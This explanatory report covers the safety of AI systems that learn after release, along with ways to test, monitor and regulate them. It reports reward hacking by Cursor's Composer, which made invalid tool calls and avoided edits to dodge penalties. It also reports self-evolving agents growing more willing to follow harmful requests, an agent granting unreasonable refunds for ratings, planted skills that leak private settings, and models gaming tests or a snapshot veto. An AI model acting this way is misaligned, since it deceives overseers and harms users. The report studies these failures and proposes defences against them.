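A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth showing, and one with a 10% chance isn't. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

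Cursor uses a policy-gradient method in which the user's response plays the role of dopamine. This kind of training works properly only on data from the current version of the model (on-policy data), so Cursor has to release each new set of weights to customers before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so Cursor can take 12 to 16 steps a day. Jackson and colleagues say that most other providers release a new model every few months.

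The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want. GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Cursor, reported a 12% higher acceptance rate for its own new model in *The road to better completions*.

Tab is the closest real product to the hypothetical CodeBot, whose weights change when programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Tab only completes code, though, so it has far fewer occasions than CodeBot to refuse a dangerous request. Jackson and colleagues don't describe any checks that a new version of Tab must pass before customers get it.

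According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor announced faster training in March 2026 for Composer, its coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of customers' interactions, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs its test suites and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the test suites cover security or refusals.

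Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to open a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward again.

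Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people who want their code to work will object to tricks. That seems right when the tricks annoy people, but the flattery in the GPT-4o update was harder to catch because many users liked it. A programmer might similarly accept insecure code that appears to work. Releasing an update every five hours keeps the tests recent, but it doesn't help with behaviour that neither the tests nor the customers detect.

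### Agents that rewrite their own notes and tools

Researchers have measured learning after release more directly in agents that store lessons from their work. The experiments took place in laboratories, but the agents learned much as a product with memory does, from their own tasks and without changes to their weights.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent work on programming problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were identical in both tests, so the difference came from the added text, although a longer prompt might have had some effect regardless of its content.

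Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). Their agents carried out only harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and stored lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured how often the agents complied. For comparison, they replaced the lessons with general instructions of the same length. The results for harmful web tasks were:

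| Model | Complied before learning | Complied with stored lessons | Complied with other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The lessons themselves therefore caused most of the increase, even though each one was harmless. The lessons described how to get things done, and seem to have made the agents more willing to act when they should have refused. When the agents could also store examples of refusing, they complied with fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

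Part of the increase reflects skill more than willingness. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In up to 17% of the web cases and between 18% and 39% of the household cases, the lesson had mainly helped the agent put its output in the right format. These agents may have looked safe before only because they had failed to carry out the instruction.

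The change can come early or late. Zhao and colleagues tested their household agents every 20 steps and found that compliance rose quickly and then stayed high, with none of the seven models returning to its starting level. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and saw little change until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Nobody could have predicted the decline from a test at round 50. But this was one simulated run with ten test questions at a time, so we can't infer from it how common such jumps are.

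Some of the most striking figures come from cases that researchers selected. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, health records and finances. It compared agents that could revise their own rules, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. An automated search rewrote the tasks to find cases in which the self-revising agent failed and its counterpart stayed safe. In the final set, the self-revising agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none.

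The zero largely results from the search. Across all the task versions the search tried, self-revising agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the others failed in 833 (24%). This eight-point gap is a fairer measure of the effect, but it isn't an estimate for ordinary use because the search targeted failures. In 242 cases only the agent without revisions failed, so learning sometimes prevented a mistake. Self-revising agents also completed more tasks in the final set (47.2% compared with 35.7%), which helps explain why a company would want them.

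Tools and skills had the highest failure rate in the final set, at 56%, compared with 39% for rules and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have removed them by default. Shao and colleagues also studied tools that agents had made themselves, and found unsafe results in about 65% of cases on average across eight models. They didn't compare these agents with ones that had made no tools, so the figure doesn't measure a change.

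Attackers can exploit the same process. Mao and colleagues alternated malicious and harmless tasks, let agents save skills from both, and then started a new session with only harmless tasks. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a small script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent leaks the settings again. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All of them saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Because nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, these results are better evidence about the effects of an attack than about ordinary use.

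Harmful behavior that a system has learned may persist despite later harmless experience. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites both its agent and its own method of improvement. Some flawed training tasks led the system to add an instruction to skip a standard website security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

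### Fine-tuning as a stand-in

Much of the evidence about the effects of changing a model's weights comes from fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model on a chosen set of examples and then stops. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training a model to be more helpful made it worse at judging which private information belongs in which setting.

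Narrow training can also have broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and found misaligned behaviour in other areas, which they called emergent misalignment. Shao and colleagues point out that Betley's team chose the insecure examples deliberately. A product that learns from thousands of programmers would be trained on good code as well as bad.

Fine-tuning changes weights by the same kind of calculation that a learning product might use, so these results show what such changes can do, but they are weak evidence of how often a product would go wrong. Learning in use could be more dangerous than fine-tuning, because a developer can inspect a fixed set of examples before training, whereas a product in use receives whatever people send it. But ordinary use is also more varied than most fine-tuning data, and that variety could protect old behaviour.

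Shao and colleagues studied something closer to continuous learning, in which models set themselves coding problems and trained on their own attempts to solve them. They trained the models for 200 steps and measured safety every ten. Safety declined gradually, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. The experiment did not involve customers, but unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the model's own behaviour determined what it learned next.

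OpenAI saw a harmless habit spread in a similar way. After the company launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI had used a reward for sounding nerdy during training, and in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

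OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI then found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's training data. It had probably reused the model's own answers as examples, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

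All of this learning happened before each version's release, so the goblins, like GPT-4o's flattery, are not an example of learning in use. They do show that a reward meant for one setting can change behaviour in others. A developer who let each customer's feedback change the same weights would have to expect some similar effects, and most unwanted habits would be harder to notice than the goblins were.

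### Smaller and reversible changes

Other measurements are less alarming. Bakman and colleagues found only a tiny fall in safety in a Llama model. The agents Zhao and colleagues studied became only 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points more likely to comply on a second set of web tests. Six of the 21 combinations in Mao and colleagues' experiment carried no harm into the new session despite repeated exposure to malicious tasks. None of these experiments used models as capable as today's best, which might learn bad lessons less readily or apply them more effectively.

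When an agent's weights stay fixed, people can also undo its learning by deleting its notes. This removes useful lessons along with harmful ones, so researchers have tried gentler methods. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Mao and colleagues checked skills when an agent saved them and again when it retrieved them. This reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, with almost no loss of useful work during the learning phase. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that people can also read stored text to see what has changed. It also expresses the hope that companies won't release agents whose weights can drift without limit.

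The type of training may matter as well. Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce answers that someone else has chosen. On-policy reinforcement learning, the kind Cursor uses, rewards or penalises answers that the model has just given, so it should have less effect on behaviour that the model rarely shows. Take the single unit in Williams's rule, with an input of 1 and a probability *p* of acting, and suppose that acting earns 1 more than staying idle. The average change in its weight per trial is

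*ηp*(1 − *p*) with reward, and *η*(1 − *p*) with supervised examples of acting.

If the unit acts 1% of the time, the supervised change is 100 times larger. A fair comparison would continue each kind of training until the model did the new task equally well, which would take more trials with the reward rule. Even so, training that builds on what a model already does is less likely to push it towards something entirely new.

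This protection is weakest for behaviour that is already common. If a model flatters people 30% of the time, the supervised change is only about three times larger, and a reward that favours flattery will quickly produce more of it. The models that trained on their own coding attempts also became less safe. On-policy training may reduce accidental damage to old behaviour, but it can't prevent a model from learning what a badly chosen reward encourages.

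## How to test and limit a system that keeps learning

Testing a learning AI system is easier than testing an animal in one respect, because a developer can copy software exactly. Pascoli and colleagues could not measure the same mouse's synapses before and after punishment, but a developer can save a snapshot of an AI system, let the system learn for a month, and ask both versions the same questions. The developer can also give two copies of a snapshot different experiences. If the copies then differ in the same way each time the experiment is repeated, the experiences must be responsible.

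Developers can also pause learning by switching off the update rule while the system goes on answering questions, whereas a brain keeps changing while someone examines it. If the system has learned something harmful, developers can restore an earlier snapshot. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests requiring detailed logs of what a system learns in use. If developers also saved regular snapshots, they could quickly find when a fault appeared. Suppose there are 1,000 snapshots in order, the first sound and the last faulty, and the fault never went away once it appeared. Testing the middle snapshot shows which half contains the change, and continuing to halve the range this way finds the first faulty snapshot in about ten tests.

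A snapshot has to contain everything that affects later learning, including stored notes and any running averages the update rule keeps. Restoring it can't undo what the system has already done, such as emailing a customer's password to a stranger.

### One update, many copies

If many copies of an AI system share their weights or memory, a single update can change all of them at once. By contrast, a person who picks up a bad habit at work can pass it on only by example or instruction, and each colleague has to learn it separately.

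*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an argument by Alex Mallen that some values are especially likely to spread through shared memory. A system that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to other copies, unlike one that only wants to finish its task. This is mostly speculation about future systems. In the documented cases of language models trying to influence other models' training, the models were playing characters that valued their own survival or replication.

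Sharing also makes testing easier, because there is only one system and the developer can test each update before sending it out. If every copy learns separately, a fault stays in the copy where it arose, but there are far more systems to check. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In her other scenario, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about them.

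### Letting copies learn before release

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a system before release in a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", where testers start many copies from the same snapshot and let each learn over a long series of sessions. The testers can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own review of its work. At regular intervals, the testers switch off learning, measure the system's abilities and behaviour, and switch learning on again.

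Researchers have already run simpler trials of this kind. *MedEvoEval* (2026) tested AI doctors several times on the same 500 simulated cases. They passed 5.6% of the cases without memory, 9.6% on a first run with a memory that started empty, and 24.4% and 28.4% on the next two runs. Some of this improvement may come from remembering particular cases, so the researchers also compared an agent with a well-filled memory to one with no memory on a held-out set. But the agent with memory kept adding to it during that comparison, so the test could change the agent being tested.

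*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents with and without memory the same emails in the same order. The agents with memory committed more safety violations. But the kinds of email changed over time, so a rising total of violations couldn't show whether longer exposure made the agents less safe. The researchers therefore saved the memory after different amounts of email and tested each snapshot with the same questions, so that a change in the answers couldn't come from a change in the questions.

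A trial should also include events outside ordinary use. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that most memory benchmarks measure an agent at a single point in time and assume its memory system stays the same. In real use, developers replace the model behind the memory, or clear or move the memory. Notes that were harmless with the old model could affect the new one differently.

The main weakness of these trials is their lack of realism. Testers can invent a memory as large as one built up over months of use, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the chains of cause and effect inside it are much harder to invent. Real memories record decisions that led to events, which led to further decisions. A system might also recognise the trial and behave differently. Even with realistic inputs, the trials could miss a rare end state or fail to predict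 the behaviour of a system that is very sensitive to small differences.

These tests are also expensive. Testing 200 copies over 500 sessions each, with 1,000 questions per copy after every 50 sessions, requires 100,000 sessions and two million scored answers. Testers may have to start again when the developer replaces the underlying model.

### Monitors that forecast change

The records from long trials can be used to train a predictive monitor, a separate program that forecasts how a system will change. In simplified notation, the monitor is a function *F* that estimates the behavioural profile *b* after *h* more turns:

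estimate of *b*<sub>t+h</sub> = *F*(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t+1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t+h</sub>).

Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is the system's present state and the *x* terms are the inputs it will receive. Each trial provides many examples of a state, the inputs that followed, and the behaviour testers later measured. The monitor can therefore be trained as an ordinary prediction problem, without anyone understanding exactly how the state changes.

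Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitor to give reliable probabilities. If it gives many copies a 20% chance of starting to leak private data within 50 sessions, about a fifth of them should do so. It should also report when a system is becoming harder to predict or when someone seems to be manipulating it. The developer could then pause learning or restore an earlier snapshot before anything went wrong.

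The simulated customer-service agent studied by Shao and colleagues behaved much worse soon after it received a high rating for an unreasonable refund. A monitor might learn to treat such a rating as a warning, but only if similar events had occurred often enough in the trials. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a working example by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation. Forecasting months of changes to memory or weights is much harder, partly because nobody knows the future inputs. The monitor would have to predict those too, or make separate forecasts for several possibilities.

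### Testing a sample of copies

Once a system is in use, the developer can test some of the copies that people have been using. If a fault is present in a proportion *p* of copies, the chance of finding at least one faulty copy among *n* chosen at random is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a million copies learn separately, the developer tests 1,000 of them, and the test always detects the fault when it is present.

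| Copies with the fault | Number in a million | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% |

Testing 1,000 copies will therefore very likely find common faults but miss rare ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten faulty copies in the bottom row, the developer would have to test about 259,000. If the test detects the 0.5% fault only half the time, the chance of finding it in a sample of 1,000 falls from 99% to 92%. The results also go out of date as the copies keep learning.

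Even a rare fault can matter if the harm is severe enough. A company may find it tolerable for ten assistants to leak their owners' medical records, but it would not be tolerable for ten to help someone make a biological weapon.

A monitor could greatly reduce the testing needed to find the faulty copies. If it flagged every faulty copy and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag the ten faulty copies and about 10,000 others, and the developer could test them all. Almost every alarm would be false, so automatically restoring each flagged copy would take away useful learning from about 10,000 customers. And if the trials used to train the monitor never produced this fault, the monitor might miss all ten.

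### Measuring drift between versions

Drift statistics compare two versions of a system on the same requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple one for consecutive versions *t* and *t* + 1:

*D*<sub>t,t+1</sub> = Pr[*g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>t+1</sub>(*x*)].

The function *g* gives the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Suppose 15 requests out of 1,000 change from a refusal to an answer, and another 15 change from an answer to a refusal. The refusal rate stays the same, but *D* is 0.03, and the developer knows which 30 requests to inspect.

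*D* doesn't detect changes in the content of answers. If both versions answer a medical question but the new one recommends a dangerous dose, *D* stays the same. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers too, and testing with new kinds of request as well as a permanent set. Random variation also affects *D*. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on it half the time, so testers need to know how large *D* is when the model hasn't changed.

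Comparing only consecutive versions can also hide a large total change. If *D* is 0.01 for each of 50 updates, the latest version could differ from the released one on anywhere from none to half of all requests. Barez proposes limits on how far a system can move from the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic retest when it drifts too far. Choosing a measure of distance is difficult because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

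Chan suggests some tests that might take few enough resources to run often. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws change. But the test checks only consistency, so a car that ignored red lights at all hours would pass. Chan also mentions probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and can perform about as well as classifiers that need far more computation. She notes that researchers haven't yet applied these methods to continual learning and that the methods probably aren't sufficient.

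Barez hopes that testers will eventually be able to check whether the mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, though he acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet. If 50 internal features produced a model's refusals, checking those after every batch of updates would be far quicker than trying thousands of prompts, and could reveal damage before behaviour changed. But in mice, the cells active at a given place in a maze can change over weeks while the mice still know the maze. If a network's features shifted in the same way, a check designed for the release snapshot could raise false alarms.

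### Keeping updates within proven limits

A developer can try to rule out bad changes in advance instead of looking for them afterwards. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start with a trained network, a set of test examples and a minimum score. They look for a region around the present weights in which every set of weights achieves at least that score on the examples. Whenever training would move the weights outside this region, the method moves them back to a nearby point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

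The lopsided two-weight network from earlier, with weights of 10 and 0.1, shows how this works. One training step raised its output from 1 to 3.00. If the developer confines the first weight to between 9.5 and 10.5 and the second to between 0.095 and 0.105, the output must stay between about 0.90 and 1.10. The same training step would raise the second weight to 0.3, but the developer would move it back to 0.105, and the output would be only 1.05. Calculating the output range requires access to the weights.

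For a real network, the method carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. These limits become less useful as networks get deeper. For example, in a chain of 20 weights that can each rise by 5%, the output could reach 2.65 times its original value. The calculation also overestimates the danger because it combines worst cases that could never occur together. To keep the guarantee, the method may have to allow almost no change in the early layers of a deep network.

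The experiments were small. One used a network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each, plus a final layer, which learned to recognise five pairs of handwritten digits one pair after another. Another used ResNet18, a standard image network, but changed only its final classifier. For text, the researchers trained a single layer on the numerical summaries that existing language models produce, to recognise hate speech or positive and negative reviews. Accuracy was often similar to that of methods without a guarantee, such as elastic weight consolidation. But the text guarantees covered only the added layer, not the weights inside the language models.

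A guarantee can also prevent useful learning. In one of the digit experiments, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% on average, with wide variation, when the researchers used examples from that task to decide which weights needed room to change. A developer often won't have such examples, because a product that learns in use will encounter tasks nobody planned for.

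The number and choice of test examples also limit the guarantee. With 1,000 examples, a standard statistical bound requires a margin of about 3.9 percentage points for 95% confidence, so the developer needs a worst-case score of 93.9% on the examples to guarantee 90% accuracy. With 10,000, the margin falls to 1.2 points. The bound assumes that future requests resemble the examples, but an attacker can easily send requests that don't. To protect refusals, the developer would also need a way of scoring them that works with this calculation.

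### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

Liu, Lu and colleagues (*In-Cell Learning*, 2026) use much larger models but guarantee something different. Developers often shrink a model by rounding its weights. The file then stores each weight as one of 16 codes, which the computer combines with a scale shared by a group of weights. If neighbouring values in one group are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so it can change within that range without changing the code in the file.

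The method trains a small adjustment for each weight and keeps it inside the range with a formula like

*w* = *ŵ* + *M* tanh(*a*),

where *ŵ* is the released value, *M* is the largest allowed change and *a* is what training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so if *ŵ* is 0.3 and *M* is 0.05, *w* stays between 0.25 and 0.35 however long training continues. The developer then rounds the weights again and compares every code with the released file. The adjustments form a separate file, and subtracting them restores the original model exactly.

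On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method taught the model 83 to 99% of a set of real facts. The researchers also ran longer sequences and larger models:

| Model size | What the researchers did | Result | Weights that matched the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Six tasks in a row, with practice on earlier ones | Every task kept at least 84.9% of what the model first learned | All 1.4 billion checked |
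| 8 billion | The same, run twice | Every task kept at least 92.8% | All 6.9 billion checked |
| 27 billion | A single run on new facts | The model recalled 25.4% of them | All 24 billion checked |

A model's behaviour can change even when its released file does not. Liu and colleagues say that tests done on the release do not carry over to the updated model, because it now computes something different. Over one full sequence, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 percentage points. In another experiment, they forced an update whose training had gone badly wrong into the allowed ranges. Every weight still rounded to the released code, but the model's perplexity was about two million, which means it could barely predict the next word.

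Each task also uses up some of the model's room for learning, which eventually runs out. In the 1.7-billion-parameter sequences, the total a model could absorb was about 2.3 to 3.4 times what it absorbed from the first task. The developer can make more room by rounding the adjusted weights to new codes, but this changes the file and creates a new version to test. Even with this step, the 8-billion-parameter model learned less from each new task. In one run, its score on the task it had just learned fell from 0.76 at the start of the sequence to 0.38 at the end.

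The practical gain is mostly in record-keeping. An operator always knows exactly which tested version the system started from and can return to it, though an ordinary backup or a removable LoRA module offers that too. The ranges also limit each weight, and in 16 comparable runs they reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. This is useful evidence that the ranges restrain learning, but it is much weaker than a guarantee about the model's outputs.

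### Limiting what a system can learn

A simpler approach is to limit how much experience a system accumulates. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest letting it learn only as long as forecasts of its behaviour remain reliable. If testers could predict its behaviour for only 100 sessions, the developer could reset it after 100. Users would lose useful lessons along with bad ones, so the developer would be under pressure to raise the limit. The limit also does little about a single lesson that greatly changes the system's behaviour.

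Developers could instead be more selective about what becomes permanent. Abbas and colleagues recommend storing new information in an external memory first, observing how the system uses it, and changing the weights only for patterns that prove stable. They base this on the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly. Barez would separate the parts of a system that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably in a large language model.

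*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues for keeping as much learning as possible in readable text. Its example is Claude Code, which writes notes that people can read, edit and delete. It should also be clear which notes the agent has retrieved and how they affected its reasoning. The hope is that once companies have built tools around readable memory, they will find it difficult to switch to something harder to inspect.

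Text can also replace some weight training. In a method by Biddulph and Carroll, a second language model reads a set of answers and the rewards they earned, then rewrites the first model's instructions to earn more reward. Anyone can read the new instructions and see what strategy the model has been told to follow. They acknowledge that a single set of instructions may not hold everything useful and that the method performs worse than training the weights by reward. Byrnes argues that open-ended learning is impossible without changing weights. If he is right, an agent that learns only through readable text could still do many jobs, but companies would have a strong reason to build agents whose weights keep changing.

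Readable notes can become inaccurate when an agent repeatedly summarises them. For example, "prefers not to have meetings on Fridays" could become "dislikes meetings" and then "never schedule meetings". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this by converting the current memory and an accurate reference record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between them. This works only if someone has kept an accurate record, and the distance may be very small between two notes that differ by a single "not".

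A note can also be accurate and harmless in itself but have a bad effect, like the lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Someone reading those lessons one by one might have found nothing to delete, so people still need to test how the agent behaves with its notes in place.

### When tests become lessons

All of these methods rely on repeated testing. Chan warns that models may adapt to evaluations that developers keep reusing, especially if the results feed back into learning. Barez similarly objects that a system that learns from being evaluated may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe.

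The most direct solution is to copy the system, switch off learning in the copy, test the copy and then delete it. The system in use then has no record of the test. This is an advantage over testing people, who remember an exam and can prepare for the next one. If the product normally learns within a conversation, testers should leave that learning on and discard the copy after each conversation, or they will be testing a different product.

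But the developer still learns from the results. Suppose a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer discards every update that fails and tries another. After 20 harmful updates, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. The developer has then selected an update because it passed, even though nothing from the test has entered the system's memory. New questions for each round would help, as would a separate set that the developer uses rarely and never to choose between updates.

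The test questions may also appear online, where the system could read them while doing ordinary work, and this is harder to prevent. Deleting the copy also doesn't help with models that can already tell a test from real use. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by using requests that resemble real ones, but a copy of someone's assistant may contain private messages that testers have no right to read.

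### Giving an earlier snapshot a veto

Byrnes has suggested that developers could occasionally run an earlier snapshot of a learning system and let it veto some of the later version's actions. He compares the problem to that of a newly elected president who wants to stay honest. The president can give the bank passwords to a trustworthy accountant, but can't reliably control what their future self will want. Unlike the president, a developer can bring back an earlier version of the system to check on the later one.

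In one version of the idea, the system would propose a new rule for its memory, such as "approve refunds without asking if the customer is upset". The developer would show the release snapshot the rule and examples of what the system would do with it, and save the rule only if the snapshot approved. If the system changed its weights instead, the snapshot would have to judge samples of the updated system's answers, because a weight change isn't readable. The snapshot doesn't learn, so the release tests still apply to it. But they may not show how well it judges another system, so testers would need to measure that separately.

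Byrnes calls the idea reasonable and perhaps good, but doubts that it would solve the problem. The later version might learn to trick or manipulate the earlier one. It will often know more, and if it can see which proposals fail, it can learn to get proposals past the veto. The later version might also have changed for the better, and then the snapshot would hold it back. For instance, a snapshot from before a security hole was discovered might reject a sensible new precaution as unnecessary.

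The developer could replace the snapshot from time to time so that it keeps up, but this weakens the protection. Suppose each snapshot accepts changes that leave the share of dangerous requests granted no more than one percentage point above its own level. If the developer keeps the release version as the judge, the total rise cannot exceed one point. If the latest approved version becomes the judge every month, the share could rise 12 points in a year without a veto.

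## How regulators treat people, medical devices and AI that change after approval

People keep learning after they pass a test, so regulators have long had to decide when to test them again. In Britain, someone who passes the driving test at 17 may never take it again. Drivers renew their licences at 70 and every three years after that, but without another test. Bad driving can lead to a retest, since a new driver who collects six penalty points within two years of passing loses the licence and has to pass again.

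Airlines must test their pilots repeatedly. Under the standard US rule (14 CFR 121.441), a captain must have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months, and must have either passed a check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six. For other pilots, the intervals are 24 and 12 months. Captains also need a yearly line check, in which a check pilot watches them fly a normal route. Many US airlines instead follow an approved alternative programme with its own schedule. European rules (ORO.FC.230) normally require a proficiency check every six months and a line check every 12.

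### Why one test is often enough for a driver

A driver's synapses keep changing in response to reward after the driving test. Someone who glances at a phone while driving usually reads the message and arrives safely, so the habit can easily grow. The examiner saw about 40 minutes of careful driving and can't know about the habit.

We accept the risk that drivers will change after their test partly because people are alike. The examiner doesn't check whether a candidate fears injury or minds hurting a child, because nearly everyone does. We also know roughly how people change after they pass, because millions have done so before. Much of our confidence therefore comes from knowing how people learn, and the test adds only a little information about the candidate. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares current AI evaluations to a driving test in which the car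 modifies itself afterwards. We don't have similar experience of how such cars change.

One driver can also do only limited harm, and a bad habit stays with the driver who learned it. An airliner carries hundreds of people, and its pilots need emergency skills they may never use in ordinary flying, so these skills can fade unnoticed. A bad update to an AI system with shared weights reaches every user.

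Liability gives drivers a reason to correct their own habits, because a driver who causes a crash may lose money, their licence or their freedom. An AI system has none of these to lose, so liability has to put pressure on the company instead. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether the product is defective. But a court still has to establish what caused the harm, which Barez points out could be the original training, later learning or both.

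### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

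The FDA described these plans in detail in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, issued in August 2025, has the same title and the same three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan.

The manufacturer first describes each change it intends to make. It says whether software will make the change automatically, how often updates will come, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer propose only a few specific changes that it can test.

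A protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The people developing the model must not have access to the test data. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which makes it harder for small declines to add up unnoticed. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the change.

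The last part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the manufacturer makes them all.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. Suppose the original detects 90% of them and the plan allows a loss of up to three percentage points, so a retrained version must detect at least 87%. If it detects 89% of 1,000 test emergencies, its true rate, allowing for chance, could be as low as about 87.1%, which just passes. If it detects 89% of only 200, its true rate could be as low as 84.7%, and the manufacturer would have to withhold the update.

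If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission before marketing the device for that purpose, because the plan didn't include that improvement. Even a planned change needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. For example, retraining ventilator software for a group of patients named in the plan falls outside the plan if the manufacturer has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission too.

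### Monitoring after the update

The FDA expects manufacturers to track both harmful events and performance as they make changes. It suggests they consider in advance how they would notice a decline in performance in one group of patients, and when they would return devices to an earlier version. The existing system for reporting harm is poorly suited to gradual decline. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 943 reports about 823 AI devices, which noted that a slow loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event. A monitor that missed slightly more emergencies each month might therefore never be reported.

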